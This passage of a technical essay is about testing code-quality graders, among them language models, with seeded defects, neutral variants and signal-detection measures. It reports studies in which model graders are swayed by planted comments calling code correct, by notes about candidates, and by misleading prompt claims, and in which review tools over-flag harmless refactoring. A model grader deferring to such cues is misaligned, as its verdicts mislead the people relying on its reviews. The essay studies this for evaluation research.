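$$\mathrm{Erosion} = \frac{H}{T}.$$

The square root makes branching count for more than length. Quadrupling a function's complexity quadruples its mass, but quadrupling its lines only doubles the mass.

Suppose a program has five functions. One has 25 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is $12 \times \sqrt{25} = 60$. The other four each have 16 lines and a complexity of 4, so each has a mass of 16. The total is 124, and only the large function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 60/124, or 0.48. If no rule flags any line and no code repeats, verbosity is 0. The scores of seven degraded variants follow.

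| Variant | Lines | Total mass | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | 89 | 124 | 0.48 | 0 |
| One small function copied | 105 | 140 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| One small function copied and rewritten | 105 | 140 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Large function copied | 114 | 184 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Two small functions merged | 89 | 132 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Three small functions merged | 89 | 145 | 0.41 | 0 |
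| All four small functions merged | 89 | 164 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shared module-level state | 91 | 124 | 0.48 | 0 |

Copying a small function produces 32 clone lines out of 105, 16 in the original and 16 in the copy. Verbosity correctly rises to 0.30. Erosion falls, because the copy adds 16 to the total mass and nothing to the mass above the cutoff. A grader based on erosion alone would therefore rate the program with the duplicate as better.

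Let $m$ be the mass of the copied function. If the function is below the cutoff, copying it changes erosion from $H/T$ to $H/(T+m)$, which is lower whenever $H$ is above zero. If the function is above the cutoff, erosion becomes $(H+m)/(T+m)$, which is higher unless erosion was already 1. Copying the large function, for example, raises erosion to 120/184, or 0.65. The same kind of defect can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on which function the experimenter copies.

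Both measures do worse on the rewritten copy, which represents a type 4 clone and is assumed in the table to have the same length and complexity as the original. A clone detector that compares text or structure finds no match, so verbosity stays at 0 while erosion improves. Verbosity would have improved too if the reference had contained some flagged lines. With 18 flagged lines, for instance, it would have fallen from 0.20 (18/89) to 0.17 (18/105). This defect is worth planting because Orlanski and colleagues have seen agents rewrite logic that the program already contains instead of reusing it.

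Merging functions shows how the cutoff affects erosion. Each small function has three decisions, and a merged function has all the decisions of its parts, so merging two functions gives a complexity of 7 and merging three gives 10. Neither exceeds the cutoff of 10, so the merged function's extra mass only enlarges the denominator, and erosion falls to 0.46 and then to 0.41. Merging four functions raises the complexity to 13 and the mass to $13 \times \sqrt{64} = 104$. Everything in the program is then above the cutoff, so erosion jumps to 1.0. An experimenter who planted only the mildest merge would conclude that erosion moves in the wrong direction for this defect, while one who planted only the most severe would conclude that it detects the defect perfectly.

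Erosion cannot rise above 1.0, so it stays there even if someone merges the last two functions into one with a complexity of 24 and a mass of about 226.

Orlanski and colleagues tried cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12, each with three ways of accounting for size, and the relation between erosion and an agent's later results was much the same in all nine versions. This suggests that the choice of cutoff matters little for averages over many programs, but it can still matter when comparing two programs. With a cutoff of 8, the variant with three merged functions scores 0.89 instead of 0.41.

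Adding shared state barely changes the measures. The last row assumes that the program gains one line at module level and one more inside a small function, as the pricing module did. The function's mass rises from 16 to about 16.5, and erosion falls slightly, from 0.484 to 0.482, when it should rise. Neither formula accounts for one function reading data that another writes, so there's no reason to expect a better result with other numbers.

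Total mass does better than either score. It rises for every defect in the table, though only by about 0.5 for shared state. Orlanski and colleagues divide by it to compare programs of different sizes, since the total grows with the program. An experimenter comparing a reference with its own variant doesn't have that problem and could use the total directly. The total can still mislead, because merging functions that contain no branches lowers it, and replacing a clever arithmetic expression with a clear `if` statement raises it.

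Erosion can't detect defects in a short program whose functions are all simple. In the pricing module, it is 0 before and after each defect, including the merged `order_total`. In a long program, a small defect has little effect on any score calculated as a share of the whole. Adding the 16-line copy to a clean program of 10,000 lines raises verbosity from 0 to 0.003. A test that plants one defect per variant should therefore score the edited files as well as the whole program, to distinguish measures that can't detect the defect from those that detect it but are diluted by the program's size.

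### The scores on real programs

Agents' programs in SlopCodeBench average 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, while the 473 comparison repositories average 0.19 and 0.34. Sebastian worked from an earlier release with 48 repositories, in which verbosity was 0.33 for agents and 0.15 for repositories. He judged both measures promising because they separated established code from AI-written code well. He then scored some of his own AI-written projects, found verbosity up to 0.4 and erosion up to 0.75, and concluded that the gap probably wasn't an artefact of the benchmark.

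The gap is large, but telling two populations apart is easier than telling a program from a worse copy of itself. The repositories differ from the benchmark programs in purpose, age and development process, and Orlanski and colleagues say that they are not a matched baseline. Some respected projects also score badly. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. The scientific library SciPy has an erosion of 0.441. A reader who knows these projects may consider the duplication or the long numerical routines sensible, but the formulas cannot account for that.

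Changes over time are closer to what a seeded-defect test measures, because both compare the same program before and after. Between checkpoints, the verbosity of agents' code rose by an average of 0.0144 and its erosion by 0.0264. In the repositories, they rose by 0.0022 and 0.0053 between sampled commits. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole new feature and a commit may add very little, but it is clear enough that both measures rose faster in the agents' code.

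For example, in an early run, Opus 4.6 spent eight checkpoints building a tool for evaluating digital circuits. Its `main` function grew from 84 lines to 1,099 and its complexity rose from 29 to 285, which increased its mass about 36-fold. Nine of the function's branches, one for each command, repeated the same code for reading arguments. The function therefore contains both defects from the previous section, the merged function and the clone. Both are too large to dismiss as a matter of taste, and far larger than most planted defects.

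The leaderboard listed 34 runs in November 2026. GPT 6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had the highest rate of strictly solved checkpoints, at 16.33%. A checkpoint is strictly solved only if the code also passes the tests from earlier checkpoints. The run's verbosity of 0.158 is slightly better than the average repository's, but its erosion of 0.559 is much worse.

| Run | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
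|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra, highest effort | 16.33% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium effort | 14.80% | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| Opus 5.5, highest effort | 12.76% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.29% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Fable 5.1, highest effort | 13.27% | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| GPT 6 Sol, highest effort | 13.27% | 0.754 | 0.363 |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium effort | 15.31% | 0.789 | 0.391 |

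Higher effort goes with lower erosion and lower verbosity for all three models that appear twice. It doesn't reliably go with more solved checkpoints.

GPT 6 Sol's results also show how a combined score can hide a defect. Clones make up 2.5% of its code at medium effort and 20.3% at the highest effort. Its verbosity score, which combines clones with other flagged lines, is still lower at the highest effort because the drop in other flagged lines outweighed the added clones. The combined score alone would therefore make the code with far more duplication look cleaner. A seeded-defect test is more informative when it reports the clone share and the flagged share separately.

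The verbosity score also depends on the version of the rule set. In June 2026, Snorkel AI listed a GPT 5.5 run with an erosion of 0.494 and a verbosity of 0.269. By November, the same run's verbosity had risen to 0.319, while its erosion was unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the rules changed, not the code. The paper describes 137 rules, while the leaderboard now lists 205 distinct ones. The comparison between GPT 6 Astra and the repositories is therefore rough, and an experimenter has to score the reference and all its variants with one fixed set of rules.

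### Do the scores predict later work?

Poor maintainability is supposed to make later changes harder. SlopCodeBench can test this, unlike most seeded-defect tests, because an agent makes the next change and its cost is recorded. Orlanski and colleagues compared each program's scores with what the agent spent on the following checkpoint. Cost had a correlation of 0.167 with erosion and 0.502 with the number of lines. The highest complexity of any function also predicted cost better than erosion did. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next tests.

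This supports Sebastian's preference for line counts, and it fits the comparison of human and AI-written functions that Kadam reviews, in which complexity measures added little once the researchers had controlled for size. Some of the advantage may be mechanical, though, because a longer program gives an agent more text to read and so costs more to extend, even if its design is excellent. A person who already knows the program doesn't reread all of it for each change. Erosion is a share, so it largely excludes the effect of size.

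In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to avoid needless checks, deep nesting, trivial wrappers and oversized functions. For GPT 5.4, erosion fell from 0.509 to 0.280 and verbosity from 0.327 to 0.237. The model passed the new tests at 25.51% of checkpoints, up from 23.47%, and the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.72 to $0.90. In the first version of the study, statistical tests found no difference in any kind of pass rate, and code written under the stricter prompt started out better but deteriorated just as fast.

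Halving erosion did not make the programs measurably easier to extend within a handful of checkpoints. The programs may be too short for bad structure to hurt, or agents may cope with long functions better than people do. Erosion and verbosity may also measure the appearance of poor design more than its consequences. Orlanski and colleagues had already noted in the benchmark's first release, in December 2025, that their use of the word "slop" implied no judgement of a program's overall quality.

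### Planting clones to test clone detectors

Verbosity can be no more accurate than the clone detector it relies on. In 2009, Chanchal Roy and James Cordy proposed a framework for testing clone detectors by injecting copied code, an idea borrowed from mutation testing. The framework takes a fragment of real code, edits a copy in one of the ways programmers edit pasted code, and inserts the copy into the program. Some edits change only the layout or comments, while others rename variables, replace an expression, or add or delete a line. The clone detector then runs on the altered program.

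The experimenter knows where both fragments of each planted pair are, so a planted pair that the detector fails to report is a definite miss. The detector's recall is the share of planted pairs it reports, and planting many copies of each kind shows which edits the detector misses. False alarms are harder to count because someone has to check whether each unplanted pair it reports is a genuine clone that was already in the program.

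Testing a clone detector differs from testing a quality grader because the detector only has to find the copied pair, whether or not the copy does any harm. The ground truth is therefore much firmer, but high recall on planted clones does not show whether a score built on the detector falls by a reasonable amount.

The other way to test a detector is to collect clones that programmers produced in the course of their work. Roy and Cordy's 2018 retrospective, *Benchmarks for Software Clone Detection*, traces this effort from its start in 2008, with 15 C and Java systems totaling about seven million lines, to BigCloneBench, which has eight million hand-checked clone pairs from more than 25,000 projects and 365 million lines. Such a collection reflects the natural proportions of each kind of clone, while injection supplies every kind evenly, including kinds that are rare or that people overlook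 when they label pairs.

For a measure such as verbosity, it makes sense to run the injection test on the detector first. An experimenter can plant increasingly edited copies of one function and note when the detector stops matching them. In the five-function program, verbosity drops from 0.30 to 0 at that point, although the maintainer still has two functions to correct instead of one. Clone detectors also usually ignore repeats below a minimum size, because short fragments such as `return None` are very common. The two-line copy of `percent_of` would probably go undetected for that reason alone.

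### What linters report about redefinitions and shared state

A clone detector treats a redefined function with an identical body as another exact clone. In the five-function program, it would produce the same scores as the first copy, with higher verbosity and lower erosion. A reader could not tell from either score that one of the two functions never runs, but linters have rules that detect such redefinitions.

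Ruff's rule F811 misses the module in which the dictionary `CARRIERS` keeps the earlier `shipping` function in use. Pylint's function-redefined check flags it, because that check applies whether or not the earlier definition has been used. Both rules check names and ignore what the functions contain, so they treat a harmless repetition the same as a second definition with the wrong shipping threshold. Neither flags `tax_on`, because its name is new.

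Whether a grade reflects a defect can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the linter's rules. Pylint's default score starts at 10 and subtracts ten times the number of messages per statement, with each error counting five times as much as a lesser message. Pylint classes a redefinition as an error, so one redefinition lowers the score by $10 \times 5/20 = 2.5$ points in a program of 20 statements, but by only 0.025 points in a program of 2,000. A grader that rounds to one decimal place would register the defect in the short program and usually miss it in the long one, even though Pylint issues the same warning for both. Recording the individual warnings alongside the score lets an experimenter distinguish a defect the linter missed from one whose warning barely changed the score.

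Pylint also warns about `global` statements, which Python requires when a function assigns a new value to a module-level name. The degraded pricing module shares state without one. The line `_customer["is_member"] = is_member` changes the contents of a dictionary but doesn't reassign the name `_customer`, so Python requires no declaration and Pylint gives no warning. If the experimenter had stored the membership in a plain module-level variable, `order_total` would have needed `global`, and Pylint would have flagged it. The two variants charge the same prices and mix up customers in the same way, so the experimenter needs to test both to find out whether the linter detects the dependency or only the keyword.

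## How can a test separate detection of a defect from a reaction to any change?

Suppose a language-model grader gives the reference pricing module 8 out of 10 and the variant with the shared customer dictionary 6. The grader may have detected the hidden dependency between the functions. It may also have reacted to the extra lines, an unfamiliar variable name or some other trace of editing. To find out, the experimenter needs a variant with a harmless edit. If harmless edits lower the score just as often, the drop to 6 is weak evidence that the grader detected the dependency.

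Graders that measure similarity to a reference solution are the extreme case, because almost any edit lowers their scores. Such a grader could mark down many degraded variants without detecting any defects. Language models can have a milder version of this weakness. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of automated code review, lists oversensitivity to modification as a common cause of false alarms, because the tools tend to treat any large change or refactoring as a potential risk.

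### Neutral variants

A neutral variant is a copy that differs from the reference about as much as the degraded variant does, but that reviewers judge no worse. For the duplicated helper in the pricing module, the experimenter could use this pair:

```python
# degraded: the new function repeats the rounding formula
def tax_on(base, rate):
    return round(base * rate / 100)

def order_total(lines, is_member):
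    ...
    return net + tax_on(net, TAX_RATE)

# neutral: the new function reuses percent_of
def tax_on(net):
    return percent_of(net, TAX_RATE)

def order_total(lines, is_member):
    ...
    return net + tax_on(net)
```

Each variant adds a two-line function with the same name and changes one existing line, but only the degraded variant requires the maintainer to correct the rounding rule in two places instead of one. A grader that penalises length or new functions marks both variants down, while one that responds to duplication marks down only the degraded variant.

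Structural defects need larger neutral edits. In the shared-state variant, `discount` reads the membership from a dictionary. A neutral counterpart could have `order_total` choose the discount rate and pass it to `discount` as an argument. Both edits rework the same two functions and change what `discount` accepts, but only the shared-state edit hides a dependency.

Whether an edit is neutral depends on what the grader is supposed to measure. An unused function is a fair control in a test of correctness because it doesn't affect whether the program works, but in a test of quality it is dead code, and a grader is right to mark it down. Blind reviewers should therefore check the neutral variants as well as the degraded ones. Some may find a one-line `tax_on` function pointless, and if most reviewers prefer the reference, the variant is not neutral. An edit that most reviewers consider an improvement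 is also unsuitable, because it makes false alarms look rarer than they are.

A more demanding control contains code that resembles the defect but is harmless. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, built 48 pairs of this kind. A backtest simulates a trading strategy on past data, and a common flaw is to let the strategy use prices that were not yet available at that point in the simulation. Each flawed item has a clean counterpart with the same strategy, dates and code style, which includes the safeguards a careful researcher would write. In one false alarm, a model reported unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set realistic ones. These are flaws of method rather than design, but lookalike controls can also test for design defects. For the duplicated helper, the control could contain two functions with the same formula that ought to stay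 separate, for example because the tax office sets one rounding rule and the shop sets the other.

The same person or model should write both the degraded and the neutral variants. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that language-model graders may favour text that resembles their own output. If a model from the grader's family degrades human-written code, that preference could cancel out the penalty for the defect. If the same model also writes the neutral variants, the preference affects both kinds and the comparison stays fair.

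### Scoring the versions

Each reference now has at least one degraded and one neutral variant. The grader scores each version in its own fresh conversation, in random order and without file names, edit history or any other hint about which one is the original. The experimenter decides beforehand what counts as marking down, for example a score at least one point below the reference's, and applies that rule to both kinds of variant.

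A grader that chooses between two versions should see each pair in both orders. If the reference always came first, a grader that always picked the first program would appear to detect every defect. A stricter rule counts a variant as marked down only when the grader prefers the reference in both positions. A grader that chose at random would still meet this rule for about a quarter of the variants, both degraded and neutral.

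The order in which a grader sees two versions affects its choice often enough to matter. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders on pairs of code completions, code edits and chat answers from which developers had already chosen one. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer on 55.6% of all code-completion pairs, and on 68.1% of those where its answer was valid and stayed the same when the order changed. The two figures imply that its answer was invalid or changed with the order for about 18% of the pairs. For GPT-5 on code edits, the share was about 24%. The developers' choices reflect quality as well as correctness, so this experiment is more relevant to quality graders than most. Scoring each version separately avoids the problem, and the graders in the study that did this showed no order effect.

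Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) measured this with 5,352 pairs of programs, repairs or unit tests, each pair containing one correct candidate and one incorrect one. A GPT model of unspecified version repeated its verdict in 85% of comparisons of newly written programs, 93% of those of repairs and 70% of those of tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, the figures were 59%, 66% and 50%. Random verdicts would match 50% of the time. Current models may be more consistent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed, although with only 20 repeats the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%.

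Running the grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise, but it also strengthens whatever tendency the grader already has, including a wrong one. If a grader marks a variant down with a probability of 0.7 on each run, the majority of five runs marks it down with a probability of 0.84, while a probability of 0.4 falls to 0.32.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of degraded variants that the grader marks down, and the false-alarm rate is the share of neutral variants that it marks down. Suppose two graders score the same 40 variants of each kind:

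| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded variants marked down | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Neutral variants marked down | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 1.53 |

A test with only degraded variants would favour grader A. But A also marks down half of the harmless edits, so many of its hits may have nothing to do with the defects. The last row combines the two rates into a measure of how well each grader tells degraded variants from neutral ones:

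$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.8)\approx 0.84$ and $z(0.1)\approx -1.28$. For grader A, $d'$ is $0.84 - 0 = 0.84$, and for grader B it is $0.25 - (-1.28) = 1.53$. A grader that flags both kinds of variant at the same rate has a $d'$ of 0, whatever that rate is.

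The formula comes from signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two cases apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence an observer requires before reporting a signal (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026). Applied to code, the theory assumes that each variant produces some amount of evidence that quality has fallen, and that the grader marks the variant down when this evidence exceeds its criterion. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for neutral variants and another of equal width for degraded variants. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is $d'$.

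Grader A has a lower threshold for marking code down than grader B. If A's threshold were raised so that A marked down only 10% of the neutral variants, as B does, A's hit rate would fall to about 33%, well below B's 60%. If B's threshold were lowered so that B marked down half of them, B's hit rate would rise to about 94%. Harsh scoring, which Wang and colleagues observed in language models, could therefore raise a grader's hit rate without making it better at detecting defects.

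Changing a language model's settings can alter its sensitivity as well as its threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would shift only the threshold, and found that it changed both. An experimenter who changes the temperature or the prompt therefore has to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate again.

The formula fails at rates of 0 and 1, where $z$ is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of variants marked down and 1 to the total. A similarity measure that marks down all 40 variants of each kind then has a rate of 40.5/41 for both, so its $d'$ is correctly 0. If the grader gives numerical scores, the experimenter can also compare every degraded variant with every neutral one and report how often the degraded one scores lower. This method needs no threshold and doesn't assume that scores follow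 a bell curve. If graders A and B did fit the bell-curve model, the degraded variant would score lower in about 72% of comparisons for A and 86% for B.

Real graders can show the same pattern as A and B. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 rejected 12 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, for a $d'$ of about 0.80. At medium effort, it rejected 20 wrong patches but also 7 correct ones, and $d'$ fell to 0.49. At high effort, it rejected 27 wrong patches and 4 correct ones, and $d'$ rose to 1.18. Opus 5.5, the largest model, reached 1.69 at high effort, rejecting 30 wrong patches and 2 correct ones. The models judged correctness and were told not to reject a patch for its style or complexity, so these results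 show how $d'$ behaves, not how well the models grade quality.

### How many variants are enough?

Grader A's hit rate of 0.80 comes from only 40 variants, and another 40 would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed rate $p$ among $n$ variants, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{k^2}{n}}, \qquad k = 1.96.$$

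With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 40$, the interval for Grader A's hit rate runs from about 0.65 to 0.90. It overlaps with Grader B's, which runs from 0.45 to 0.74. The false-alarm rates are easier to separate because their intervals don't overlap: 0.35 to 0.65 for A and 0.04 to 0.23 for B.

The uncertainty in $d'$ combines that of both rates. Its standard error is about 0.30 for A and 0.34 for B, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 if the errors are independent. B's $d'$ was 0.69 higher in this sample, but the sample is too small to rule out that the two graders are equally good. The same rates from 70 variants of each kind would be just enough to rule that out.

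Since both graders scored the same variants, the experimenter can learn more by examining the variants on which they disagreed. Shen and colleagues compared effort levels this way. At high effort, Opus 5.5 caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed only one that it had caught at low effort. If effort made no difference, each of those 14 patches would be equally likely to be caught only at high effort or only at low effort, and a split of at least 13 to 1 in favour of high effort would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

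All these calculations assume that the variants are independent, and variants of one reference are not. Suppose the 40 degraded variants come from five programs, eight from each. If one program is short and tidy, the grader may spot all eight of its defects, and if another is long and confusing, the grader may miss all eight. A sixth program could change the result considerably, while a ninth variant of the tidy one would add almost nothing. With $m$ variants per reference and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on variants of the same reference, $n$ variants are worth roughly

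$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For $m = 8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 40 variants are worth about 9, and the interval for grader A's hit rate widens to between 0.47 and 0.95. Ulesov and colleagues calculate Wilson intervals from 48 pairs built on a fixed set of trading strategies, so their intervals are probably too narrow as well.

It is therefore better to use many references with a few variants each than a few references with many. Grading the same variant five times doesn't help here, because it still tests only one variant. To calculate an interval that accounts for the grouping, the experimenter can draw whole references at random with replacement, recompute both rates and $d'$ from all their variants, and repeat this a few thousand times.

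### What an alarm is worth in ordinary use

A seeded-defect test usually contains as many degraded variants as neutral ones, but in real projects most changes may be harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes make the code worse, and the graders flag the same shares of harmful and harmless changes as they did in the test. Grader A flags 80 of the 100 harmful changes and 450 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. Grader B flags 60 harmful changes and 90 harmless ones, so 40% of its alarms are correct. A team using A would catch 20 more harmful changes than a team using B, but would have to check 380 more alarms.

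In general, if a share $w$ of the changes are worse, and $h$ and $f$ are the hit rate and false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{wh}{wh + (1-w)f}.$$

When $w$ is small, the false-alarm rate matters most. Halving grader B's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 40% to 57%. Raising its hit rate from 60% to 100% would raise that share only to 53%.

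Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the benchmark's original tests are wrong. At the rates from their experiment, about two thirds of Opus 5.5's rejections at high effort would be right, compared with roughly a quarter of Haiku 5.5's at medium effort. Review by Opus 5.5 would raise the share of correct patches only modestly, from 83.3% without a reviewer to 91.2% among those it accepts.

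These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. After collecting their data, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 patches and changed 11 labels. For 32 of the 55 patches they still counted as wrong, the failing test may check for something the task didn't require, so accepting some of those patches may have been correct. A quality test has the same weakness wherever reviewers disagree about which edits are harmless.

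### Similarity to the reference

Several groups have measured how strongly graders respond to features that should not affect the grade. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) examined four measures that compare a program with a reference solution: CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore. Developers use these measures to estimate whether the two programs do the same thing, so the experiment concerns correctness. An ideal measure would give full marks to every program equivalent to the reference, however different it looked.

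Dristi and Dwyer used four measures to score 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs with the same behaviour. All four scores rose with the similarity of the text and structure, with correlations of 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. They then made small edits that changed what a program does, such as turning `!=` into `==` in a function that checks for palindromes. CodeBLEU gave the broken programs an average of 0.97 and the working rewrites 0.49, and the other three measures also scored the broken programs higher. Their benchmark, LoCaL, contains 3,117 such pairs.

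In a seeded-defect test, the size of the edit therefore largely determines the score. The line that exposes the parser's state in Lin and colleagues' Click variant would barely lower the score, while a thorough and beneficial refactoring would lower it a great deal. Neutral variants of the same size as the degraded ones reveal this, because the similarity score drops by about the same amount for both.

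Training can reduce the problem. When Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore, a trained model, entirely on LoCaL pairs, its average error on unseen LoCaL pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.07. Its error on the ordinary pairs it was originally meant for rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48.

### Comments, names and claims of authorship

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested language models with programs from a beginners' programming contest. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of five languages, removed all comments, and asked six models whether each program was correct. Then they made one change to the program that did not affect its behaviour and asked again. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs, with $d'$ calculated from the published rates.

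| Change | Incorrect programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 15.3% | 1.36 |
| Comment saying that the code is correct | 51.0% | 7.8% | 1.44 |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 60.8% | 15.4% | 1.29 |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | 71.0% | 20.4% | 1.38 |
| Comment describing the wrong task | 82.5% | 39.5% | 1.20 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 55.4% | 12.7% | 1.28 |
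| One unused function | 67.2% | 22.3% | 1.21 |

The share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected ranged from 7.8% to 39.5%, but $d'$ stayed between 1.20 and 1.44. With 200 programs of each kind, the differences in $d'$ could be chance. The changes mostly moved the model's threshold for rejecting a program and did little to its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A comment describing the wrong task raised the share of incorrect programs rejected by 19 percentage points. In a test without correct programs, that increase would look like better grading.

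Other models' judgments changed more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 64.2% of the correct Python programs without comments and 82.8% when a comment called them correct. For Llama 3.1 70B, the comment raised the acceptance rate from 49.0% to 83.3%. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before deciding roughly halved the average effect on incorrect programs, but its overall accuracy without any added influence fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

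All of these were judgments of correctness, and only some of the changes would be neutral in a test of quality. A comment that praises the code or names its author doesn't affect how easy the code is to maintain. But a comment that describes the wrong task would mislead the next developer, and random names and unused functions are standard examples of poor quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more likely to call a program correct as the random names grew from 2 to 48 letters. With eight unused functions, it accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, but rejected only 47% of the incorrect ones, down from 64%. A quality grader with the same tendency would reward these defects. Moon and colleagues didn't ask for quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt about maintainability would produce this tendency.

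The six models are also old, so it is less clear how strongly current models respond to such comments. Shen and colleagues plan to add a note from the patch's author to their reviews by Claude 5.5 models.

### Notes about the candidates

Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged and added a note to the prompt. In one version, they described the first candidate as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. In others, they called the first candidate a refined revision, attributed it to a well-known model or described it as long and detailed. They asked which answer was of better quality but always counted the candidate that had passed the tests as the right choice, so the results again concern correctness.

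Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct program 61.0% of the time when it came first and 44.3% when it came second. With the note about tone, the figures were 92.6% and 8.4%, which means the model chose the first program about 92% of the time, whichever one was correct. An experimenter who had always put the correct program first would have wrongly concluded that the note turned a poor grader into an excellent one. If choosing the first program counts as an alarm, the difference between the two $z$ values fell from 0.14 to 0.07, so the model could hardly tell the programs apart with or without the note.

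The same note raised the share of repeated comparisons that gave the same verdict from 59% to 86%. Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the false-alarm rate, because a grader that follows an irrelevant cue will also give consistent verdicts.

Notes about length had the opposite effect. When the note called the first program long and detailed, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct program 30.4% of the time if it came first and 72.1% if it came second. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, shifted in the same directions but less. However, it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and its accuracy figures exclude the rest.

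For the GPT model, Zhao and colleagues tested the notes only with the correct answer first. A note calling that answer a refined revision raised accuracy on programs from 80.0% to 89.2%, and a note calling it long and detailed lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The notes affected the verdicts, but without a test in the opposite order, we can't tell whether the model became better at recognising correct programs or only more inclined to choose the first answer.

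### What the prompt claims about the code

A prompt can also move the threshold by suggesting what the grader will find. When Ulesov and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to audit trading code without listing the possible flaws, it detected 35 of the 48 flawed programs but also flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones. With a list, it detected all 48 flawed programs and flagged 10 clean ones. After adding to the prompt that clean programs were common, they found that the model detected all 48 flawed programs and flagged no clean ones.

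Three of the four models tested with that last prompt detected every flaw, so they would have ranked equal on hit rate alone. But they wrongly flagged between none and 38 of the 48 clean programs, with GPT-4o mini flagging the most. DeepSeek's false alarms also varied with the role the prompt assigned. It flagged no clean programs as an auditor, five as a sceptical reviewer and six as a risk manager, and it found no additional flaws in the latter two roles.

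Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) provide the most direct evidence on quality in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 175 programs for each of four code smells and asked how severe the smell was. Then they repeated the question with a misleading claim, such as that the code had passed a static analysis tool without warnings. Between 38% and 73% of the answers changed, depending on the model, the smell and the claim.

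These figures overstate the effect of the claims, because each misleading prompt also asked the model to assign a severity of "none". A model that complied may have been following that instruction rather than deferring to an opinion. All three claims also suggested the code was clean, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a prompt can lead the models to report a defect that isn't there.

A changed answer also isn't necessarily a worse one. For feature envy, Qwen2.5-Coder changed 72.57% of its answers under each of the three misleading claims and correctly identified no smells. Most likely, it answered "none" for all 175 programs each time. In that case, it must have reported feature envy in 127 of them when the prompt was neutral. The full collection that the programs came from contains only 42 examples of that smell, so at least 85 of the 127 reports were false alarms. The claims would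 then have changed the grader from flagging most programs to flagging none, and it would have been useless in both cases.

Fahad and colleagues also tried a prompt that presented the claim as unverified and made the model work through a checklist of evidence before deciding. The share of changed answers fell to between 12% and 46%. Qwen2.5-Coder now found 39% of the programs with feature envy, but only 35% of the programs it flagged had it.

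## Do language-model graders mark degraded code down?

Language-model graders usually give a lower score when the degradation adds a bug or makes the code almost unreadable. There is less evidence about code that still works and is only harder to maintain, and it suggests that graders do worse there. In the largest experiment, graders were only slightly better than chance at telling clean programs from degraded ones, although the way their answers were counted may explain part of that result.

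### How AXIOM builds programs of known quality

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, AXIOMBench, with a method called AXIOM. It scores each program from 0 to 5 by how much work the program still needs before release. Programs scoring 3 to 5 run correctly and differ only in quality, while those scoring 1 or 2 have bugs. Each of the 45 rewriting rules has a ceiling, the highest score a program can keep after a model applies the rule.

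| Ceiling | Number of rules | Example |
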